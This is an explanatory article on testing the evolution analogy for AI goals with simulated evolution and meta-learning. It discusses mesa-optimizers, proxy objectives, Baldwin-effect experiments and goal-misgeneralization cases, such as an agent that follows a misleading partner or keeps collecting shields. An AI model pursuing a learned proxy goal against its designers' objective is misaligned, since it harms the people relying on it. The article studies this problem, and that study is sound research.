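# Simulated evolution and meta-learning as tests of the evolution analogy for AI goals

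## The argument from evolution and how a nested simulation can test it

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems, that uses human evolution to predict what goals these systems may have. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, and over a very long time it produced human beings, who learn, plan and pursue goals. But people mostly pursue food, sex, status, friendship and family, and hardly anyone tries to leave as many descendants as possible. AI developers also produce their systems through a long process of keeping what scores well. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its score. So the resulting systems may also pursue goals other than the one the score measures.

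Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. An outer optimizer that selects learners by their results produces learners with objectives of their own.
2. Those objectives differ from the objective by which the optimizer selects.
3. The difference does harm when conditions change.
4. The training of AI systems resembles human evolution in whatever causes all this.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the argument's usual vocabulary. The base optimizer is the process that does the selecting. If it produces a system that itself searches for good actions or plans, that system is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. Evolution is the base optimizer for human brains, which are mesa-optimizers, and the two objectives differ when, for example, someone decides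 not to have children. The paper relies little on this comparison, which a footnote calls "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

The weight rests on more general arguments, and two of them are worth having in hand because a simulation can check them. One supports the first premise. Suppose the environment comes in $N$ variants, each of which demands its own behaviour, and the base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a learner that can do $x$ bits of optimizing on the spot costs $f(x)$. The rest goes into ready-made behaviour, spread over all the variants, so each variant gets

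$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x)=N$. The more varied the world, the greater the benefit of investing in something that adapts by itself. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this toy model makes many questionable assumptions, but it predicts that varied worlds should favour learners over fixed habits, and that the reverse should hold in uniform worlds.

Their other argument supports the second premise and concerns the resources a goal requires. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. An inborn dislike of pain takes far less computation. Early humans also could not see DNA, so the genome would have had to encode the concept of genetic fitness, whereas a liking for food attaches to something the senses already detect. On this account, we should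 expect selection with limited computation and genetic information to produce proxies, which are things that go along with the real objective in training conditions but are not the same as it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy much more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, they describe squirrels that hoard nuts without knowing about winter, and humans who like sugar because sweetness once correlated with nutrition. Soares stated the third premise on the podcast Clearer Thinking when he said that a small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what benefited them became a big one once people invented fast food.

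Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects that nobody trains AI by running an outer optimizer over short-lived learners that each start from scratch. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves grant that gradient descent and natural selection differ greatly.

The human case is also less clear than it looks. The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that goals can differ from the criterion of selection, but holds that most people do want a future full of people like themselves, which makes them fairly well aligned with evolution. *A lot of people want kids*, another page from the book's website, replies that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks. It adds that many parents would welcome a treatment that replaced their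 children's DNA if it kept the children healthy. A third essay, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputes that evolution optimized humans for fitness at all. Looking at humans seems unlikely to settle this. Human evolution ran once, and nobody wrote down its objective, so each side can choose the description of fitness that suits it.

### A learner inside an optimizer

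A nested computer simulation removes those obstacles because the experimenter places a learner inside an outer optimizer and specifies exactly what the optimizer selects for. The inner loop is the learning that one agent does within its lifetime. The outer loop is the slow process that scores whole lifetimes and adjusts what the next agents start with. The criterion it scores them by is called the outer objective, or fitness when the outer loop is evolution.

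Let $\theta$ stand for the outer parameters, meaning whatever the outer loop adjusts: a genome, a set of starting weights, a learning rule, a reward function. Let $\phi$ stand for what the agent changes as it learns. (The letters follow *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023).) A lifetime of $T$ steps is then a chain of updates,

$$\phi_{t+1}=U_\theta(\phi_t,x_t),\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1,$$

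where $x_t$ is the agent's experience at step $t$ and $U_\theta$ is the way of learning that $\theta$ lays down. The whole history of the lifetime, $\tau$, receives a score $F(\tau)$. The outer loop looks for

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\big[F(\tau(\theta,e))\big],$$

the parameters with the best average score over environments $e$ drawn from a distribution $p$. In the plain version only $\theta$ passes to the next generation. What the agent learned, $\phi$, dies with it. An environment unlike those in $p$ is off-distribution.

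The score $F$ depends only on what happened in the lifetime. If an agent has an objective of its own, that objective affects the score only through the agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues express this as two nested maximizations, in which the base optimizer picks parameters by the resulting behaviour and the mesa-objective determines that behaviour. Two agents with different objectives but the same behaviour across $p$ therefore get the same score, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

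Most inner loops use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. A reward function computes that number from the agent's situation. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation, so an agent can learn that a path is good before it reaches the food at the end.

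Two methods are common for the outer loop. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of different $\theta$, runs a lifetime for each, and fills the next population with altered copies of the best scorers. It needs only the scores. A meta-gradient is the slope of the score with respect to $\theta$. Computing it requires differentiating through the learning process, because $\theta$ shapes every update, the updates produce $\phi$, and $\phi$ produces the behaviour that is scored. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes the usual shortcut of tracing the effect back through only the last $K$ updates, because the full history takes too much computation. This leaves out effects of $\theta$ that take more than $K$ updates to appear.

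An experimenter can rerun a nested simulation from a different random start, change its fitness function, or move the finished agents into a new world and observe what they do. Biologists cannot do this with human evolution. The fourth premise is harder to test this way, since simulating evolution is not the same as training a language model. But the experimenter can vary the features that differ between the two, such as the size of the genome or the number of learning steps per outer step, and see which results still hold.

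### Difference in form, goal failure and competence failure

"The agent pursues something other than fitness" can mean several things, which a small example helps to distinguish. In the example, foragers live in a grid world where a red berry gives one unit of energy and a blue berry gives none. The outer loop scores each forager by the energy it has gathered over its life. The genome contains a reward function, which after many generations has settled on +1 for every red thing eaten. A newborn forager does not know where the red berries grow and has to learn this during its lifetime. The numbers below are invented.

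| Conditions | Trained forager eats | Its energy | Energy of a random walker (5 red, 5 blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As during selection | 20 red, 0 blue | +20 | +5 |
| Red berries cost one unit, blue berries give one | 20 red, 0 blue | −20 | 0 |
| Original berries, forager's vision upside down | 2 red, 2 blue | +2 | +5 |

In the environment where selection took place, the reward function and the outer objective differ only in form. The reward function counts red things and the outer objective counts energy, but the forager still does very well. The proxy may even help it, because each berry gives immediate feedback while the fitness score arrives at the end of life. Finding that an evolved reward function looks nothing like the fitness function therefore shows only that the two differ in form.

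When the berries swap roles and the red ones become poisonous, the forager has a goal failure. It still learns the terrain and finds the red patches efficiently, but it poisons itself. When its vision is turned upside down, it has a competence failure, bumping into things and gathering without any clear target. Fitness falls in both cases, so the experimenter has to look at what the forager gathered to tell the two failures apart.

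*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world should reduce incompetence but can make matters worse for an agent that plans towards the wrong goal. For example, a forager that seeks out poisonous berries would eat thirty instead of twenty if it had a better map.

How the evolved reward is defined matters a good deal here. If the genome had encoded +1 for every rise in energy, the same forager could have learned within its lifetime to switch to blue berries. That reward still differs in form from a lifetime total, but it works after this particular change.

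*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the contrast in a single trained agent. In a three-dimensional world, the agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated well but followed the partner, even though it could observe the penalty for each mistake. It ended up with far less reward than if it had stood still.

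Goal failure can also be partial. In another test, similar to the berry world, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples, though it did not ignore apples altogether. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

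Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formally distinguish goal failures from competence failures by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a new environment. The first is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, which gives the path probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The second is a mixture of fixed policies that pursue no goal, which gives it probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They classify the behaviour as a goal failure if the agent's reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They computed both probabilities explicitly in a small gridworld, but richer settings require judgement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice, partly because pursuing the wrong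 goal may itself make a system perform incompetently.

### Inner objectives that the experimenter wrote in, and those one must infer

In the berry world, the inner objective is a reward function written explicitly in the genome $\theta$. The programmer supplies a standard learning algorithm that increases the reward from this function. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subgoals, describes systems of this type, in which the outer loop learns a reward function for each subgoal and the inner loop learns to obtain that reward. The experimenter can print the evolved reward function and compare it with $F$ line by line.

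This setup is convenient, but the programmer gives the learner its own objective from the first generation. An experiment of this type can therefore show whether the evolved objective differs from fitness and whether the difference does harm in a new world, but it cannot test the first premise, that selection produces such learners to begin with. Even the printed reward function may not show what the agent pursues, since a policy trained on one reward can come to pursue a proxy for it.

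Other experimenters leave the slot out. They take a recurrent neural network, which has a memory because it feeds its activity back into itself, and let the outer loop adjust its weights over many tasks that each require learning. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the outer loop can shape the weights into a learning algorithm that runs in the network's activity and keeps learning after the weights are frozen. Hubinger and colleagues judged this line of work the closest that machine learning had come to mesa-optimizers by 2019. These experiments can test the first premise, because nobody programmed the network to learn or gave it a goal.

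But now the objective has to be inferred, usually from behaviour, which is weak evidence. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a mesa-optimizer to contain an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Behaviour reveals only a "behavioural objective", a goal that would account for what the system does. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues explicitly accept this weaker notion, and their definition of goal failure doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

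Several goals may also fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay next to a tall wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. Both "go right" and "go to the tall wall" fit that behaviour, and they favoured "go right" only after a further series of experiments.

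## The Baldwin effect: simulations in which learning guides evolution

What an animal learns during its life does not enter its genes, but learning can still affect which genes spread. An animal that learns something useful may leave more offspring than it would have by instinct alone. In 1896 J. M. Baldwin argued that behaviour which one generation has to learn can become inborn in its distant descendants this way. Morgan and Osborn proposed much the same idea that year.

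Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* describes two parts of the effect, the benefits of learning and its drawbacks. The benefits are easiest to see on a fitness landscape, an imaginary map where each genome is a location and its fitness is the height of the ground. Evolution climbs by small changes, so it has no slope to follow toward a lone spike on a flat plain. But an agent that learns tries behaviours close to the one it was born with, so its genome scores about as well as the best behaviour it can reach. Learning therefore creates slopes around the spike that evolution can climb.

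Once the whole population can learn a behaviour, agents born with more of it already in place have an advantage, because learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes. In a stable environment, instinct gradually replaces learning, a process the biologist C. H. Waddington called genetic assimilation.

### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, set out to show how large the effect can be. Each agent has a neural network with 20 possible connections and a genome with one gene per connection. A gene of type 1 includes the connection, a gene of type 0 leaves it out, and a gene of type ? adds a switch that the agent sets by learning. Only one wiring improves fitness, by convention the one with all 20 connections present, so 1 is always correct and 0 is always wrong. An agent with 19 correct connections is no fitter than an agent with none.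 Without learning, there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible genomes, and evolution can do no better than random search.

Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the remaining numbers. The population has 1,000 agents, and each gene starts as ? with a chance of 1/2 and as 1 or 0 with a chance of 1/4 each. An agent's lifetime consists of up to 1,000 guesses, in each of which it sets all its switches at random. If it hits on the right wiring, the switches freeze. With $n$ guesses left at that point, its fitness is

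$$F = 1+\frac{19\,n}{1000}.$$

An agent born with the complete wiring scores 20, and an agent that never finds it scores 1. Fitter agents become parents more often, and each child combines stretches of two parents' genomes. Children do not inherit the switch settings their parents found.

An agent with even one wrong gene can never succeed, however long it guesses. The chance of having none is $0.75^{20}\approx 0.0032$, so only about three of the first 1,000 agents could learn the wiring. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, estimates that about two agents succeed and reports that his simulations matched this. But his formula assumes ten learnable genes per agent. In an agent without wrong genes, each gene has a 2/3 chance of being learnable, so the average is about 13, and the expected number of successes drops to roughly 0.6.

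One success is enough to change everything, because everyone else has a fitness of 1. With $q$ learnable genes and no wrong ones, each guess succeeds with probability $p=2^{-q}$, so for $q\geq 1$ the expected fitness is

$$F(q)=20-\frac{19}{1000}\cdot\frac{1-(1-p)^{1000}}{p}.$$

The last fraction is the average number of guesses the agent uses up.

| Learnable genes, no wrong ones | Average guesses used | Expected fitness |
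|---|---|---|
| 13 | 941 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 639 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 440 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 251 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

Learning creates slopes around the spike in fitness, because each learnable gene that becomes a correct one shortens the search, and the fitness formula rewards a short search. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports a run of this model in which the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations. After 50 generations, about 55% of genes are correct and 45% are learnable. An average agent then has eleven correct genes and nine learnable ones, which gives it an expected fitness of 11.6. By that point the run has tested 50,000 genomes, whereas a blind search would need to test on the order of a million.

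Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution solve the problem without learning, partly because the search was so large. The other reason is that a perfect genome, if one turned up, would mate with an ordinary one, which would break up the combination. A perfect agent would leave on average fewer than one perfect child, so the discovery would die out. With learning, children who inherit most of the wiring can learn the rest, and the average rises above one.

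Hinton and Nowlan's simulation adds to the first premise of the evolution analogy, that selection produces learners. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses a toy model to predict that selection favours learners in varied environments and fixed habits in uniform ones. Hinton and Nowlan's environment never varies, yet learners take over the population because evolution cannot find the right fixed habit without them. The toy model may be right about where evolution ends up but miss what happens along the way. However, the simulation does not show selection inventing learning, since the programmers made half of all genes learnable in the first generation and supplied the guessing procedure.

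Cooperation can also create slopes, as Houghton showed by substituting it for learning. In his version, 1,024 agents without any learnable genes form random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has the correct form. The average number of correct genes climbed quickly to about 16 and then slowly towards 20, while without cooperation the population made no progress. Both models work because a partly correct genome is rewarded.

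### Why so many genes stay learnable

Nine of the twenty genes are still learnable after 50 generations, which is odd if each additional correct gene helps. Hinton and Nowlan point out that there is very little selection pressure on the last few learnable genes, since an organism needs only a few guesses to set a few switches. The table supports this, because going from one learnable gene to none raises fitness by only 0.2%. But weak selection does not explain a halt at nine, where one more correct gene would raise fitness by about 30%.

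Inman Harvey gave a better explanation in 1993, when he wrote about "the puzzle of the persistent question marks". *The rise and fall of learning* (Watson and Wiles, 2002) summarizes the causes as hitchhiking and genetic drift. The first successful agents have so many descendants that their whole genomes spread, including their learnable genes. Drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next, can then remove the remaining correct forms at some positions. Belew notes that Hinton and Nowlan used no mutation, so a form that has vanished from a position cannot come back. Harvey also ran the model with mutation for 500 generations. Turney reports that the learnable genes kept declining but never disappeared, because mutation kept producing new ones and selection against the last few was too weak to remove them.

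### When learned behaviour becomes innate

Learning can slow evolution down, as Keesing and Stork found in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*. Turney complains that many of his colleagues treat the Baldwin effect as mere synergy, as if adding learning to evolution always helped. Keesing and Stork evolved 200 small networks that had to recognize the letters A to E in 9-by-9-pixel images. A 490-bit genome set each network's starting weights, and the network then trained on examples with a standard learning rule. Its fitness was the number of letters it classified correctly after training. To see what had entered the genes, Keesing and Stork also measured how well the networks did before any training.

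After 100 generations, the networks did best at birth if their ancestors had received a moderate amount of training. With 500 training examples per lifetime, every network became perfect, so good and bad genomes had equally many offspring and the genes stopped improving. This was worse than no learning. When every network received 20 examples, the population did about twice as well as evolution alone. When each received a random number between 0 and 40, it did about four times as well. Some networks in the varied population got almost no training and had to rely on their genes.

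Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, isolated the condition behind this. If an agent is born with behaviour $I$ and learns behaviour $J$, its fitness is

$$F = f(J)-C(I,J),$$

where $f(J)$ is the fitness of an agent born with $J$ and $C(I,J)$ is the cost of learning it. When learning costs nothing, every agent that reaches $J$ scores the same, wherever it started, and selection has no preference for those born closer to it.

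In Mayley's experiment the genome and the behaviour were both strings of 20 bits, and fitness was the number of 1s in the behaviour. An agent could improve its behaviour by flipping one bit. Mayley ran populations of 100 agents for 100 generations, with twenty runs per condition. When an agent that used learning lost half a point of fitness, about 90% of the final population was born with the complete behaviour. When learning had no fitness penalty, only about 15% was. Mayley calculated that random mutation alone would produce about 18%, so he concluded that no assimilation had taken place in that case.

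The second condition he found is that a small change in behaviour must correspond to a small change in the genome. To test this, he scrambled the translation from genome to behaviour so that an agent that learned to flip one bit would have needed changes in 19 of its 20 genes to be born with that bit flipped. Learning still added a point to each agent's score, but evolution no longer found the best behaviour, whether or not agents were penalised for learning. Mayley considers this an extreme case, since ordinary evolutionary algorithms can move between genomes more freely than his did.

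Whether learning carries the penalty that the Baldwin effect requires depends on how the outer loop measures fitness. If fitness is total performance over the whole lifetime, as in nature, early mistakes lower the fitness of slow learners. If fitness is only the finished agent's performance, learning carries no penalty unless the experimenter adds one. Hinton and Nowlan seem to score finished agents, but their formula subtracts for every guess, which penalizes time spent learning. Keesing and Stork's networks that trained on 500 examples had no penalty for training, and their genes stagnated.

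Watson and Wiles let the amount of learning evolve. Their networks had to eat one fixed kind of food and avoid a toxin whose appearance kept changing. Each genome contained the network's starting weights and its learning rate, which is the size of the correction it makes after each mistake. A high learning rate was a disadvantage because it made networks overcorrect. The average rate rose for about 100 generations, until nearly all the networks could learn to eat correctly. It then fell, though never to zero, while the networks' inborn response to food improved.

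As the learning rate climbed in Watson and Wiles's runs, the agents' untrained response to food dropped below the level expected of random weights. Watson and Wiles suspect that small starting weights make it easier for a fast learner to find a precise solution. So while learning is strong, selection can favour agents that behave worse at birth, provided they learn well. These runs show that the rise and fall of learning can happen, but not that it is common, because Watson and Wiles deliberately tuned the task until only one or two agents in the first generation could barely learn it.

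### Who decides that the learner has succeeded

The simulations so far concern how much agents learn and how much they inherit. The second premise of the evolution analogy is that the learner's objective differs from the outer one. To assess that premise, we have to look at how each agent judges whether it is doing well.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the program compares the agent's wiring with the correct wiring after every guess and freezes the switches when the two match. The same test determines fitness. The agent doesn't form its own view of which wiring is good, so it can't be mistaken about it. Keesing and Stork label their training examples with the correct letter and measure fitness by the number of letters identified correctly. Mayley states as an assumption that learning and evolution use the same fitness measure.

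If the correct wiring changed after 50 generations so that one of the 20 connections had to be absent, an agent with a learnable gene at that position would find the new wiring, and the program would freeze its switches there. An agent with a fixed 1 would keep guessing until it died without finding it, which is a competence failure. No agent could competently pursue the old wiring, because the program would no longer confirm it. Genetic assimilation can thus leave a population badly prepared for a new environment without giving any agent a wrong goal. Turney makes a related point about learning algorithms in *How to Shift Bias*. He compares instinct to a strong built-in assumption, which speeds up learning if it is correct but does more damage than a weak one if it is wrong.

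*Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, 1994) gave the inner and outer loops different objectives. Evolution, the outer loop, selected networks for finding food. In the inner loop, each network learned during its lifetime to predict where the food would be after its next movement. Learning to predict could improve foraging because both tasks depend on how the network's movements change its position relative to the food. It could also help because, when a network stores several associations across the same weights, relearning some of them can restore others without retraining them. Neither kind of benefit would show that evolution had produced a new goal, because the experimenters chose the prediction task and built it into every network.

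Turney lists ten trade-offs between learning and instinct, and the last is the mismatch of goals. He argues that the mismatch arises because working out what serves fitness is too hard for an animal, which is much the same reason Hubinger and colleagues give for proxies. In an example from his own work, a program learned to classify cases accurately while evolution scored it by the cost of its classifications. Here too the designer picked both objectives. Turney expected such splits to become more common as people applied evolutionary computation to harder problems.

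Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that they assume the agent can recognize the good network, and that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can start. Belew finds it nearly absurd that an animal would know when its neural wiring is correct, but quite plausible that it can recognize when it has found something good. But an animal's sense of what is good also evolved, and it can be wrong. To find out whether selection produces learners with their own objectives, an experimenter has to let the genome determine what the learner counts as success.

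## Agents that inherit a means of judging their own actions

An animal that learns from the results of its actions needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. It could learn this too, but it would need another standard to guide that learning. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, conclude that at least one of these standards must be innate. They call it a motivation system, and pleasure and pain are familiar examples.

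Starting in the early 1990s, researchers used simulated evolution to produce agents that inherit a means of judging their own actions. In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano describe this as a way for evolution to turn sensory input into signals that guide learning.

### Two inherited networks

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) put agents into a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in, and walls. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses the next move from what the agent senses. The evaluation network receives the same information and produces a single number rating the situation. Learning changes only the action network, so the evaluation network keeps its weights from birth and acts as an inner objective that the genome specifies.

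Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and describe how the learning works. After each move, the agent compares its evaluation $E$ of the new situation $x_t$ with its evaluation of the previous one:

$$r_t=E(x_t)-E(x_{t-1}).$$

Training makes the last move more likely in that earlier situation if the difference is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The agent repeats this training up to 20 times, stopping early once the action network repeats a rewarded move or changes a punished one. An agent will thus learn to approach whatever its evaluation network gives a high value when nearby, whether that is plants or carnivores.

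These agents die when they run out of energy or health, and those with enough energy reproduce. No fitness function scores them. Ackley and Littman treat birth and death rates as consequences of the agents' decisions, so the outer objective is just to leave descendants in this world. Batali and Grundy consider the evaluation problem fairly easy, because the evaluation network receives the agent's own health and energy as inputs, and these determine which agents reproduce and which die. Positive weights on these inputs would be enough to make a usable standard.

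Ackley and Littman compared populations of agents that both evolved and learned with populations that only evolved or only learned. They also tested agents with fixed random weights and agents that moved at random. The populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, and those that only learned did better than those that only evolved.

They then studied the history of one successful population to find out why it lasted so long and why it died out. They attribute its longevity partly to the Baldwin effect, which made learned behaviour such as approaching plants innate, and its extinction partly to an effect they call shielding.

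### Shielding

Shielding occurs when a well-adapted inherited action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. Suppose agents are born with a strong tendency to flee carnivores. They survive regardless of how their evaluation networks rate carnivores, so mutations that affect this rating do little harm and can accumulate over many generations until the rating is badly wrong. This drift can continue as long as learning hardly changes the agents' inborn behaviour.

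Such drift could help to kill a population through the learning rule. When an agent that rates carnivores highly runs away from one, its evaluation drops, $r_t$ is negative, and learning weakens its tendency to flee. This does little damage while agents die young or rarely meet carnivores. But if they begin to live longer, or a mutation weakens the inborn tendency to flee, the high rating starts to affect behaviour. By then every agent may have it. This sequence is an inference from the design of the agents, and Ackley and Littman's population may have died out in some other way that involved shielding.

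Agents that learn to seek out carnivores would have a goal failure even in the world where their ancestors evolved. The third premise of the evolution analogy attributes the harm to changed conditions. With shielding, the change can come from within the population, when its instincts or lifespans shift and an inherited standard that had not affected behaviour starts to guide it.

Learning can also let bad genes for behaviour persist. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that individual learning kept poorly adapted agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but also hid their shortcomings. Another effect counteracted evolution until the experimenters repaired the agents' inner objective by hand, making mating always rewarding.

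### Four thousand trials of the same world

Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore chose their own settings for a world of 100 by 100 cells and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
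| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 steps, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Evolution and learning together did best, as in the original experiment. But populations with both lasted only about 60 steps longer than those with learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. The agents with learning alone inherited nothing, so selection could not improve their evaluation networks over generations, yet their populations lasted about 110 steps longer than those with fixed weights. Much of the benefit of learning in these trials therefore does not depend on an evolved standard.

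Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo mainly wanted to know whether agents would do better with short lists of graded if-then rules than with neural networks. Populations of rule-based agents survived for an average of 1,277 steps with evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone. Replacing the neural networks with rules helped more than adding evolution to a neural learner.

The trials provide little evidence about the evaluation network itself, because Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not remove it separately or measure what it had come to rate highly. Their abstract compares rule-based learners with neural agents that use "both learning and evaluation", but the figures are for learning and evolution. The trials were also far too short to test for shielding, which Ackley and Littman reported in runs of more than three million steps.

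### How closely evolved standards follow fitness

Batali and Grundy measured the evolved standards directly. They built three worlds, each with 16 numbered states and four actions. One function determines which state follows from each action, and another assigns each state a fitness of −1, 0 or +1. An agent perceives only the number of its current state, as four binary digits. It has no input for health or energy, so nothing it perceives indicates which features of the world matter for fitness.

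In the world called count-flip, each action flips one of the four digits, and fitness depends on how many digits are 1. In mod-inc, each action moves the agent forward by zero to three states, and fitness depends on the remainder when the state's number is divided by three. In small-world, each action moves the agent forward by one to three states. States numbered with multiples of four have a fitness of +1, the states immediately after them have −1, and all others have 0.

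Batali and Grundy ran every combination of world and agent design ten times, with 60 agents in each population. In the design closest to Ackley and Littman's, a fixed "reinforcement network" gives every new state a value between 0 and 1. If the value is above 0.5, training makes the last action more likely. Otherwise, it pushes the action network towards the opposite output at a tenth of the learning rate. The agents never receive the fitness values, so learning can improve their behaviour only if selection has made the reinforcement network's values correlate with fitness. Children inherit their parents' starting weights with mutations.

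An epoch is one encounter with each of the 16 states. Fitness is the average over all the agent's actions, including its early mistakes. After 200 generations, Batali and Grundy found the following:

| World | Fitness without learning | Fitness with 100 epochs | Fitness with 500 epochs | Correlation between evolved standard and fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 | about 0.25 |
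| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 | about 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 | just over 0.7 |

The correlations are for agents with 100 epochs of experience, and they were no higher after 500. The standard accounts for about 6% of the variation in fitness between states when the correlation is 0.25, and about half when it is 0.7. Learning clearly helped only in small-world, where the standard was most accurate.

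Batali and Grundy explain this by how hard each world's fitness function is to represent. If $f(e)$ is the fitness of state $e$ and $H(e_i,e_j)$ is the number of binary digits in which two states differ, they define the difficulty as

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{16\cdot 15}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{f(e_i)-f(e_j)}{H(e_i,e_j)}\right)^2}.$$

The value is low when states that look alike have similar fitness, which lets a network generalize between them. It is 0.42 in small-world, 0.57 in count-flip and 0.60 in mod-inc. Small-world's transitions between states are also comparatively regular, but choosing the right action is harder there than in count-flip because it depends on both functions at once. Splitting the problem helps in small-world because evolution can encode which states are good while each agent learns how to reach them. In the other two worlds, the separate problems are not much easier than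 the combined one.

### Distortions that evolution keeps

The evolved standards are systematically inaccurate. Batali and Grundy published the reinforcement network of one agent from generation 200 in small-world. It gives high values to the even-numbered states from 0 to 14, except 6, and low values to all the others, although only multiples of four raise the agent's fitness. An agent with a different learning design evolved an almost identical standard, which also leaves out 6.

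A simple calculation suggests that this was typical. In small-world, a preference for even numbers alone correlates with fitness at 0.71, about where the populations levelled off. This preference is also easy to encode, since checking whether a number is even requires only its last binary digit, while checking for a multiple of four requires the last two. Evolution thus seems to have produced a proxy that takes less information to encode than the real objective, much as *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts.

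The proxy works well. Before learning, the agent's most likely actions give it an average fitness of about 0.06 across the 16 states. After 100 epochs, the average is about 0.63, and the highest possible is 0.75.

Batali and Grundy argue that the distortion improves behaviour. From state 12, for example, the agent can reach state 13, which is harmful, or states 14 and 15, which are neutral. Because the reinforcement network overvalues 14, the agent learns to go there instead of 13. A standard that rewarded only multiples of four would punish every action available to the agent, leaving it no reason to avoid the harmful one. They add that overvaluing a few neutral states keeps the agent in a smaller part of the world, which it then learns more thoroughly.

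However, the distortion makes the agent miss an available fitness of +1 from two states, 7 and 11. From state 7 it can reach 8, which has a fitness of +1, or 10, which has 0. Its standard rewards both, and it learned to go to 10. From state 11 it goes to 14 when it could have gone to 12. Both 10 and 14 are even numbers that aren't multiples of four.

Batali and Grundy did not test agents that had the true fitness function as their standard, so they had no direct comparison to support their claim that a distorted standard is better than an accurate one. Suppose a learner was rewarded only for multiples of four, mastered every state from which it could reach one, and acted at random in the other four states. Its average fitness would be about 0.66, slightly above the evolved agent's 0.63. This learner is idealized, since it has no trouble learning, but the calculation casts doubt on whether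 this particular distorted standard is better than an accurate one. The results do show that a simple, distorted standard can do nearly as well. The theory of optimal rewards addresses whether a limited agent can do better with a reward that differs from its designer's objective.

The agents were never tested outside the world in which they evolved, but the published standard they used to judge their actions allows some predictions. If the actions began to lead to different states, a preference for even-numbered states would still help an agent learn the new routes. If states 2, 10 and 14 became harmful, the agent would learn to seek them out because of the same preference, which would be a goal failure.

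### A standard that makes sense only in combination

Batali and Grundy also tested agents that plan one step ahead. A model network predicts which state each action leads to, the reinforcement network rates the predicted states, and the agent usually takes the action whose predicted state is rated highest. During its lifetime, the agent trains the model network on the states that actually follow its actions. Over the generations, the agents' fitness rose even though the model network's predictions became slightly less accurate.

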